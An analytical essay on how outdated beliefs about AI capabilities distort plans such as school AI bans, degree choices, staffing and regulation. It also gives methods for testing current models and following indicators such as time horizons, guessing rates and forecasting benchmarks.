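Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion one would like to be true. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, the academic who blogs as joshdmay accuses both sides of the AI debate of it. In the blogger's view, which is plausible but only an opinion, people who stand to profit from AI exaggerate it, and critics whose livelihoods it threatens accept weak arguments against it.

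Meikle tested the idea in three experiments. In one, with 802 participants, some people chose how much more or less intelligent computers are than humans, and how fast computers are improving. They then saw what their answers implied for 50 years' time, for example that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. They rated their agreement with this implication from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.29. Others compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans and averaged 4.54. The gap was wider among people who had chosen the faster growth rates, who averaged 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

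Meikle explains this by saying that people dislike the thought of machines overtaking humans but don't mind them overtaking chimpanzees. But people may also think a computer is more likely to outsmart a chimpanzee than a human. Doubting the result isn't irrational, since few things grow by 50% a year for half a century.

The other two experiments paired the same technical progress with good or bad consequences. In one, 639 people read predictions, such as that computers will be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 among those who saw only the prediction, 4.15 among those who also read that people would be free to pursue their passions, and 3.66 among those who read that it would also create mass unemployment. In the last experiment, with 909 people, agreement averaged 4.09 for the pleasant version and 3.48 for the unpleasant one.

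People rated the unpleasant versions about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. The effect is real but small, and fear may not explain all of it. Someone can believe that computers will do most tasks but doubt, as many economists do, that mass unemployment will follow. That person would have to rate the whole statement lower. Meikle also expected bad news to make people underestimate fast growth even more, but found no significant evidence of this.

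None of these experiments compared people whose own jobs were at risk with people whose jobs were safe. Most people in Anthropic's Public Record survey worried about AI taking jobs, which is some reason to doubt that the threat leads to widespread denial. A researcher could test this properly by asking translators and bakers how well AI can translate a contract, then comparing both groups' answers with AI's results on a translation test. Even then, translators might give AI a low rating because they recognize bad translations better than bakers do, rather than out of fear.

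## How outdated beliefs lead to poor plans

A translator who wrongly believes that AI can't translate a contract loses nothing until she makes a decision that depends on that belief, such as signing a three-year lease on an office. How much she loses depends partly on how old her evidence was when she signed and how long the lease binds her.

### Adding the length of the plan to the age of the evidence

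A plan has to work with whatever AI can do while the plan is in force, but the planner only has evidence from before it started. If the evidence is a months old on the first day and the plan runs for H months, then a + H months separate the evidence from the last day. Over that time, a measure that doubles every d months grows by a factor of

2^((a + H)/d)

Suppose a school adopts a two-year assessment policy in December 2026, based on a trial its teachers ran that March. The evidence is nine months old at adoption and will be 33 months old when the policy ends, so a + H is 33 months. The table uses METR's older and newer doubling times to show how much the length of tasks that agents can complete would grow after the trial.

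| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Policy starts (9 months after the trial) | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| One year in (21 months) | 8 times | 57 times |
| Policy ends (33 months) | 26 times | 575 times |

If agents could manage one-hour programming tasks in the trial, by the policy's last day they would manage 26-hour tasks at the older pace and 575-hour tasks, more than three months of full-time work, at the newer pace. Even if the school repeated the trial in December, at the newer pace agents would still manage tasks about 100 times longer by the policy's last day than in the repeated trial, because most of the change comes after the school has adopted the policy.

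These factors apply only to the measure used in the formula, here the length of software tasks. The same 33 months of progress would add about 39 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at its usual rate of increase, and could add at most two percentage points to the best score on the hardest FrontierMath problems. A history teacher can't use any of these measures to work out how much better AI will get at writing school essays, which chatbots could already do passably in March.

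Small errors in d also change the result a lot, because d is in the exponent. Rounding 3.6 months up to 4 cuts the final factor from 575 to about 300. For 575 to be right, the horizon would have to double nine times at the newer pace, and it doubled only about four times between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A chip shortage could slow the doubling, while AI that speeds up AI research could make 575 too low.

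### When the policy stops working

The final factor matters much less to the school than the date when AI can first do the work that the policy assumes it can't. Suppose the computing teachers found in March that an agent could do one-hour exercises but not the final project, which would take a professional about ten hours. The school therefore lets pupils do the project at home and counts it for 40% of the grade.

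A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the older pace and 12 at the newer one. Nine of those months had passed when the policy began, so agents would be able to do the project 14 months into the policy at the older pace, or three months in at the newer one. For the remaining 10 or 21 months of the policy, pupils could hand in a project that an agent wrote, and the grade would no longer show who can program. This estimate is uncertain, but less so than the figure of 575, because it extrapolates over far fewer doublings.

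The school can also lose by expecting too much of AI. If it drops the project because staff saw a chart of rapid AI progress, pupils miss their only long piece of programming. Dropping it will have been unnecessary if agents turn out to fail at such projects until 2029.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI in school by pupils from its programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High school students may still use AI for some purposes and must complete a 45-minute lesson on it twice a year, News From The States reported.

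Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave his reasons at a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026)). He had seen no study showing that AI benefits pupils that young, except research sponsored by AI companies. He also wanted children to work through hard problems on their own. According to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026), he doesn't use AI himself, which could have left him with a dated picture of it. But his stated reasons don't depend on how good the models are, so a new release can't refute them, though a good independent study could refute the first.

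Such a study would itself be somewhat out of date. Gabashvili measured a typical delay of nearly 16 months, so anything the mayor read in September probably tested a model from spring 2025 or earlier. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that personalized AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. When the evidence is dated and mixed, a rule that lasts one school year is a fairly cautious choice, because the city must review the evidence again before renewing the rule.

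Los Angeles went further on the same day. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after taking a course in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The school district has now blocked all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on its devices for one year (Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*), while a committee works out rules for later years.

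Both districts may find their bans hard to enforce because software companies are building AI into so many of the tools that schools use (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Banning AI on school devices also doesn't stop students from using it on a phone or laptop at home. A Los Angeles teacher who sets an essay as homework therefore still needs to know what a free chatbot can write. A teacher who thinks the ban keeps students from using AI may end up marking a chatbot's work.

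In Chicago, candidates for the school board have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium. Three years before these bans, the free version of ChatGPT was the one that failed about a fifth of the school mathematics problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's test. A three-year ban imposed then because of those failures would have lasted until late summer 2026, long after newer models had made its reasoning obsolete. A ban based on children's need for practice could still have made sense.

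### Degrees and first jobs

Choosing a degree is one of the longest-term plans people make around AI. *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes Josephine Timperman, who went to Miami University in 2024 to study business analytics and expected its specialist skills to help her find a job. Two years later, AI could easily do much of the basic statistics and coding she was learning. Other students are looking for "AI-proof" majors, but for their plans to work, their beliefs about what AI can't do will have to stay true for much longer than hers did.

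Lists of safe and unsafe degrees often rest on old evidence. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* classifies degrees by the most widely used scores for occupations' exposure to AI, which researchers calculated for GPT-4, released in March 2023. A student who used those scores to choose a four-year degree starting in autumn 2026 would need evidence from 2023 to hold in 2030. Even at the older doubling time, the formula gives a factor of more than 5,000 for that period. That figure is useless as a forecast, but it suggests that nobody can draw up a reliable list of AI-proof degrees that far ahead.

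The scores have another limitation that newer models wouldn't fix. Economic Innovation Group points out that people can't predict what will happen to employment in a job just from knowing that AI could do some of its tasks. Universities may also change what they teach, so a degree that looks exposed today could have different content by the time a first-year student finishes it.

Researchers are only now testing whether information about AI changes what students choose. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to tell some undergraduates how AI has changed various occupations and then track their courses, degrees and later jobs through official records. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, are randomly assigning whole school classes to receive different information. A third experiment, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence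 on Career Choice*, runs until the end of December 2026. Until results come in, the idea that outdated beliefs lead to bad choices of degree is a reasonable guess supported by individual stories.

A firm that stops hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work saves money immediately, but may lack experienced staff in five years if that expectation was wrong. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no statistically significant fall in job advertisements in the US occupations most exposed to AI, but they cite several papers that found losses among young and entry-level workers. Those losses wouldn't show that employers had made a mistake, because some may have judged AI correctly and others may have cut hiring for unrelated reasons.

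### Security updates and legal thresholds

A small organisation whose web contractor installs updates once a month is assuming that attackers need weeks to exploit a newly announced flaw. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK.

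A website that waited for its monthly update could have stayed open to attack for several more weeks. But SC Media UK knew of no mass attacks at that point, so most organisations that relied on the old assumption may have avoided harm. It also isn't clear how much AI helped the attackers, as opposed to the people who found the flaws. The case is better evidence of a growing risk than of an actual loss.

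Some laws contain technical numbers that can become outdated while the law is still in force. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and developers of models with such capabilities have extra duties. But developers need less computing every year to reach the same capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as the review of Cotra's 2020 model estimated, a developer could match a 2024 model two years later with a ninth of the computing. A model as capable as those the lawmakers had in mind could then fall well below the threshold.

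The threshold also counts only the computing used in training. The Act came into force in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first models that reason step by step, which can give better answers by computing for longer on each question. The lawmakers expected the number to go out of date, and the Act lets the European Commission change it without new legislation. These trends suggest that the threshold misses dangerous models, but they don't show that anyone has come to harm.

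### Job cuts that companies reversed

Some plans fail because managers expect too much of AI. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and team leaders had to answer the phones. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to think it didn't need the roles. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. It began recruiting people again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered.

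Both companies were judging a system they were running at the time, so neither was relying on old evidence. They seem to have concluded too quickly that they could do without the staff because a bot could handle many conversations. Two well-publicised cases also can't show how often this happens, because few companies announce that they have rehired people.

These stories can mislead people too. They are about voice bots and chatbots from 2024 and 2025, so a manager who cites them in December 2026 as proof that AI can't handle customer calls is using evidence at least sixteen months old. They are still a useful warning to check call volumes before dismissing anyone.

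Workers may also expect AI to affect them sooner than it will. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026, and the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. That is very high, given that American workers in a separate 2024 survey put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% a year, or about 24% over two years. People who expect to lose their jobs tend to change how much they spend, so this fear can harm them even if they keep their jobs.

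Hartley and colleagues conclude that these fears haven't come true, because layoffs in exposed occupations haven't risen significantly either. That conclusion may be premature. In March 2026 they asked workers who don't use AI for the first time, so the two years in that forecast won't be over until March 2028. People who used AI for more hours a week were also more afraid, even within the same broad occupation. These heavier users may be right about what AI can do even if they have the date wrong.

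### Telling people about AI and watching their plans

If outdated beliefs cause poor plans, correcting the beliefs should change the plans. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested this on 1,736 German tax firms between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked owners and advisers what share of the core tasks in each of four occupations a computer could already do. They then showed randomly chosen groups their answers next to official estimates from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The last column gives the average rise in respondents' own estimates among those who saw the official figures for all four occupations.

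| Occupation | Official share of tasks a computer could do | Respondents who guessed lower | Rise after seeing the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The first row exaggerates the error because nobody can guess higher than 100%. The official figures also measure only whether the technology exists for each core task, and weight every task equally. But in the other rows, most employers rated automation well below the official estimate.

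The new information made firms about 5 percentage points more likely to plan further training, from a baseline of 76%, and raised their expected profit growth by 2.6 points. Their plans to hire or dismiss people didn't change measurably, nor did the number of jobs they advertised. Some explained that tax clients want personal explanations and may bring a year's receipts in a shoebox. German law also requires licensed advisers for some filings. So these employers could underrate the technology considerably without making a hiring mistake.

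Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, ran a similar experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Some watched a two-minute video about research on AI's productivity benefits, some watched one about AI replacing workers, and the rest saw neutral facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for AI.

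The video about replacing workers made managers less keen to adopt AI. About two in three of those who saw it were less keen than the neutral group's average. They also planned to hire slightly less, but not to use more AI instead. Merritt and colleagues measured these intentions minutes after the video, so nobody knows how many managers acted on them.

Researchers have found smaller effects on what the public wants governments to do. In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. They told some that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. The dates barely changed support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest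 that people may have found it more believable than the earlier dates.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that presented invented political statements about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. About two months later, the researchers asked 2,991 of the same people again, and the differences had disappeared. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

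People may respond more strongly when they see AI do their own work. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos changed workers' support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People's responses may also depend on what they already know. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025), news about AI's effect on jobs changed opinions on regulation only modestly on average, but strongly among people who knew more about technology.

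Less is known about officials, who write the rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that asking officials to think about children born in their community today didn't significantly change whether they expected AI to be good or bad for the country by 2100. The prompt contained no news about what AI can do, so the result doesn't show how officials would respond to it.

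All of these experiments randomly assigned the information people received, so the information caused any changes they found in beliefs, intentions or policy views. None followed people for long enough to find out whether those with more accurate beliefs made better decisions, so the claim that outdated beliefs lead to losses is still an inference from the arithmetic and from individual cases. The German result also shows why better information may not change a decision, since an employer may have good reasons to keep hiring people for work that a computer could do.

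### If adoption is slow, who needs to keep up?

The slow change in those tax firms fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Narayanan added, in a conversation O'Reilly published, that adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour, which has little to do with how fast the models improve. A busy non-specialist could reasonably conclude that following the latest models isn't worth the time.

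Narayanan and Kapoor also have a good argument against reacting to every release. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, they called this strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product changed their view of where AI was heading.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a survey of 69 economists and several other groups that ended in February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but they still forecast economic growth close to its historical trend. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The paper behind the report, which has the same title (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found that experts disagreed mainly about how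 highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

Part of the survey's moderate scenario for 2030 has already happened. The scenario included AI completing coding tasks that take a person five days, and GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about that length in September 2026. It also included AI running research laboratories with little supervision and robots doing basic housework, so the full scenario hasn't happened yet. An economist who expects slow adoption could learn about Astra and reasonably keep the same growth forecast.

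The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects this approach in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become so capable that today's judgments about its limits won't matter. If that is right, past technologies are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. But the group has moved its predicted dates both earlier and later within a single year, so a head teacher can't base a timetable on them.

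Some decisions don't depend on how quickly most people adopt AI. One pupil with a chatbot can undermine a homework rule even if no teacher in the country uses AI, and one attacker can use AI to break into a website. Slow adoption by schools and companies doesn't prevent either. The speed of adoption matters much more to a student choosing an occupation, because thousands of employers have to reorganise before the work changes.

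Adoption also depends partly on what people believe. In a study by Merritt and colleagues, managers became less willing to introduce AI after watching a two-minute video, while in a study by Brüll and colleagues, firms became more open to it after seeing the official estimates. Managers who don't check what AI can do because they believe adoption is slow may be helping to keep it slow, and their companies can lose money if a competitor checks first.

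The table sorts the decisions by who would have to use AI before it affected the result.

| Decision | Who would have to use AI | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Homework and coursework rules | One pupil | Capability |
| How quickly to install security updates | One attacker | Capability |
| Technical thresholds in a law | A few developers | Capability |
| Whether to cut staff | The organisation itself | Both, tested on its own work |
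| Whether to hire beginners | The employer and its competitors | Both, over several years |
| Which degree to take | Most employers in an occupation | Adoption |
| National retraining programmes | Much of the economy | Adoption |

The sorting is rough, and it can change depending on which models people can access. Pupils can only use the models their families pay for or get free, so it is more important for a school to know about those than about the most expensive one. Someone choosing a degree also needs to consider capability, because adoption may catch up with it during a forty-year career.

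The official estimate in Germany in 2024 was that computers could already do all of a tax clerk's core tasks, yet in 2023 there were more than three vacancies for every unemployed clerk. A school-leaver who had read only the estimate would have ruled out an occupation that was short of workers, while someone who had seen only the vacancies might not ask what the job will involve by 2035.

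## How to test current systems and which indicators to follow

People with jobs can test a current model on tasks whose results they know how to judge. A tax clerk can do this with tax work, for example, but a school-leaver can't. An afternoon of testing gives much more recent evidence than published studies do. It isn't long enough to try many tasks, though, so personal tests work best alongside a few public indicators that cover more.

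The procedure below is practical advice based on ordinary statistics and the methods of professional testers. It is unproven, because no trial seems to have compared people who follow it with people who don't.

### Choosing and marking the tasks

Ten to twenty tasks from recent work are enough for a test. They should include some that AI failed when the tester last tried them, and a few so hard that every current model will probably fail them. Before running them, the tester writes down what counts as success, such as "every figure matches the accounts and no invoice is missing". Without a written standard, the tester can easily accept a wrong answer because it reads well.

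Some mistakes should fail the whole task. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes one test in the firm's index in which an agent gets no credit for finished work if it broke a rule along the way. A school could likewise fail an agent that booked a trip correctly but sent pupils' medical details to the coach company.

Marking style separately from correctness also helps. For First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, about 30 referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had written each proof. An office can do something similar by asking a colleague to mark answers from two models with the names removed.

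The tester should use one of the strongest models they can get, on a paid plan if possible, with its slower reasoning switched on. If pupils or customers will be using the free version, that needs a test of its own. For every run, the record should include:

- the model's exact name, the date and the plan
- the effort setting, and whether web search was on
- the full request and any files that went with it
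- the result, and the minutes spent checking it

The effort setting matters because the same model can perform very differently when it reasons for longer. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists GPT-6 Astra at low effort and without reasoning as separate entries. Timing tasks with a clock matters because people judge their own speed badly, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

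The tester then repeats the same tasks after major releases, each time in a new chat so that earlier answers can't help.

### Private tasks and tasks that are too hard

If the tasks and their answers are online, a later model may have seen them in training or may find them with a search. A correct answer would then show only that the model could recall it or look it up. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions private for five of the nine tests in its index, and those five carry 60% of the weight. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. It releases the solutions afterwards, so it needs ten new problems for every round.

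Many people tell a chatbot the right answer after it fails their personal test. Some companies train on conversations unless the user opts out, so the answer can end up in a later model's training data. Testers can reduce this risk by opting out where possible and never pasting the correct answer into the chat.

The very hard tasks keep the test from saturating the way public benchmarks do. Artificial Analysis had this problem with a new test of how well language models can plan and act in the physical world. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could already do most of the basic tasks in the first version, so the firm is adding harder ones.

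Testing AI on hard tasks can also show that a plan is about to fail. A computing teacher whose plan depends on AI failing at the final project should include that project in the test.

### What ten or twenty tries can show

Suppose a model succeeds at every task. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

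p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tasks tried | Highest failure rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

A model that gives ten perfect results could therefore still fail a quarter of the time. The same arithmetic applies to failures. If the charity manager's three bad summaries in February 2025 are treated as independent tries, the model's success rate could still have been as high as 63%.

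But repeated tries at one task aren't independent, so a tester learns much less from running ten tasks twice than from running twenty different ones. The table also applies only if the tasks are typical of the work. A tester who has added hard tasks should estimate the failure rate from the routine ones alone.

Few people will set up 59 tasks to rule out a failure rate above 5%. But someone who uses AI on invoices and checks each one can collect that many results in a few months of ordinary work by counting the errors. The small test can reveal large changes, such as a model succeeding at something every earlier model failed at, but it can't show that the answers are safe to use unchecked.

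### A worked example with invented results

The clerk of a small town council picks sixteen tasks. Six are routine, such as turning notes into minutes. A chatbot failed six others in 2025, including a comparison of three contractors' quotes that each covered different work. The other four seem too hard for current models, such as finding every conflict between a planning application and the local plan. On each of three dates, she tests the best model available on her paid subscription. The results are invented, so the models have letters instead of names.

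| Tasks passed | January 2026 (model A) | June 2026 (model B) | November 2026 (model C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 routine tasks | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 tasks a chatbot failed in 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 tasks that seemed out of reach | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 16 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Because she ran the same tasks each time, she can see which ones changed. From January to June, three tasks went from fail to pass and none went from pass to fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a result at least that good would be 12.5%. From June to November, four tasks improved and one got worse, for which the probability is about 19%. Neither period is strong evidence alone. Over the whole ten months, seven tasks improved and one got worse, and the probability falls to 3.5%.

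The result that got worse was for a set of minutes, where model C left out an agenda item. Six passes out of six in June had only ruled out a failure rate above 39%, so one failure in November is not surprising. She can rerun the task a few times. If model C leaves out the item every time, it probably has a weakness there.

January is a fairer starting point than the 2025 failures because she had already chosen the six tasks by then. She chose them because a chatbot had failed them in 2025, and some of those failures may have been bad luck that a second try with the same chatbot would have fixed. Measured from 2025, AI would seem to have gone from passing none of the tasks to passing five, but part of that gain might not be real.

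She also chose the mix of sixteen tests herself, so twelve passes don't mean that AI can do three-quarters of a clerk's job.

### Why "AI makes things up" needs a model and a date

In autumn 2026 the leading models differed greatly in how often they guessed when they didn't know a fact, according to October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Month measured | Share of unknown answers it guessed |
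|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

A librarian who warns colleagues that AI makes things up should say which model she means and when she tried it. The warning is fair for the first three models but not for Argon. Naming only the company isn't enough, because Google's rate of invented facts nearly tripled between Argon and Carbon. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) lists this among Carbon's drawbacks, although Carbon was the stronger model overall.

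The rate doesn't show how many false answers a user will meet, because that also depends on how much the model knows:

share of false answers = (1 − share it gets right) × guessing rate

Two models can have very different guessing rates and still give users about the same number of false answers. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest would give false answers to 5.9% of all questions. A more cautious model that gets 50% right and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest would give false answers to 5.5%. The cautious model would also say "I don't know" to more than four questions in ten, which some people would find more annoying.

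Artificial Analysis also runs this test without web search. A chatbot that searches the web may do much better, or it may repeat errors from the pages it finds.

### Five public indicators

Non-specialists can check five figures a few times a year instead of reading about every release, and still learn most of what they would get from headlines.

| Indicator | What it shows | How often it changes | How it misleads |
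|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | How models compare across many tests | With most major releases, and when the tests change | Scores from different versions don't compare, and the top model may not be open to the public |
| Time horizon | How long a software task an agent can complete | Every few months, though some models never get a figure | The error ranges are wide, and other work may go differently |
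| Guessing rate | How often a model guesses when it lacks the answer | With most major releases | A model that knows more can guess more and still make fewer errors |
| Share of people using AI | How far adoption has spread | About once a year | The wording changes the answer a lot, and wide use doesn't prove high capability |
| Panel of forecasters | What informed people expect, and why | Every few months | The members can all make the same mistake |

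Readers can follow either Epoch AI's index or Artificial Analysis', but they should stick to one, because a new version can change the gaps between models as well as their scores. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra and Google's new model, Argon, at 53 each. A month later, after the firm had moved to version 5 of its index, Astra led Argon by about seven points, but someone who had only checked in September would still think the two were equal.

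Version 4 lasted eight months. Artificial Analysis left it unchanged so that scores would stay comparable through a run of major launches, then released two new versions within four days.

Guessing counts for only 5% of the index, so if GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Argon, its score would rise by less than three points. A pharmacist should therefore look at the guessing rate itself. The index also consists mainly of English text, so it is a weak guide for someone who works in Polish or with photographs.

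Another index can rank a different model first. Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.2 first in November, while Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first. Kan and colleagues leave out government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. That is reasonable for their readers, but the town clerk can't learn much about her own work from their ranking. She also couldn't have used Gemini 4 Carbon when it reached first place in October, because Google had opened it only to selected users.

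For long tasks, METR's time horizon is the obvious measure, and the figure for an 80% success rate is more relevant to most jobs than the one for 50%. For adoption, Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults are a reasonable default, but a head teacher would learn more from a survey of pupils in her own country.

The record of LEAP, the best-known panel of forecasters, shows why forecasters' reasons are worth reading along with their median forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' 2024 score on a forecasting test by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, AI had roughly matched that score. One respondent had pointed out that with so many AI systems taking the test, one would eventually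 beat the score by chance.

A simple trend line came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* measured a gap of 0.017 points and a gain of 0.015 points over the previous year. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, about four months later than it actually did. This is only one case, and the panel's question was about AI beating people, which is harder than matching them.

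### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events, so no model can have seen the answers. Each forecast's score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04. In the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters clearly outperformed the best language model.

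The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024, and that failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there isn't one.

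Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The people in the comparison had forecast once, mostly alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and the forecasters could see the current market price. One older model's answers had matched those prices almost perfectly. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but these are fair criticisms of the design.

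*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how much forecasters added to the prices they were shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. On the site's scale, where higher is better, copying the price would score 70.9 and answering 50% to every question would score 50. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own plain models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

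This matters to anyone who asks a chatbot about their own plans, because no prediction market covers questions such as whether a particular school will get its grant. The plain models in that comparison had no search tools, so a current chatbot with web access should do better, but the results give little indication of how much better.

Metaculus collects new forecasts from professionals each season for its own contests, so it doesn't rely on the old human baseline. In 2025 the professionals won easily. In spring 2026 the ten best bots combined were 1.25 points per question behind over 99 questions, and Metaculus couldn't tell whether the difference was real. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the gap in the summer was 0.26 points. Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin" is therefore out of date,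 but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Combining more bots didn't improve the forecasts. All 274 bots combined scored 12 points per question lower than the professionals, so someone who averages the answers of every free chatbot they can find may well get a worse forecast than from the best one alone.

These contests favour specialised systems. Metaculus also entered 65 simple bots, each a general model given a news summary and a standard prompt, and only one reached the top twenty in spring. In November, Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models were about six months behind specialised ones.

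A system may also rank first partly by luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how a system could guess the winner of a presidential election and base all its other forecasts on that guess. It would fail completely half the time but could otherwise rank first.

Alexander names two kinds of question on which AI forecasters are less dependable, and planners ask both. The first kind is conditional questions, which ask what will happen if someone does something, such as whether marks will rise if a school bans phones. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these, and the experts Alexander spoke to think it still trails the best people. The second kind is questions about AI itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in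 mathematics, during the year, and it did solve one. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander reports that such forecasts have been too low every year. AI forecasters are therefore a poor way to correct outdated beliefs about AI.

### Getting a usable forecast or summary

The prompt that Metaculus gives its simple bots is a sensible template for ordinary users. It includes today's date, the exact conditions for the answer to count as yes, and a summary of recent news. Before giving a probability, the bot has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no, and one that leads to a yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, which may be exactly wrong for questions about AI.

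Readers can also compare forecasts without testing any systems themselves. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists side by side the probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasons. A probability deserves less weight if the reasons for it depend on something the reader knows to be false.

AI systems are useful for finding evidence with dates attached. Someone who wants to know whether AI can mark essays could ask an AI system for studies, along with the model tested, test date and publication date of each, and then open the pages to check these details. Practitioners recommend this, but no trial has tested it. It would have shown that the study of programmers a Chinese web portal ran as news in July 2026 was old.

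### Evidence that these habits improve accuracy

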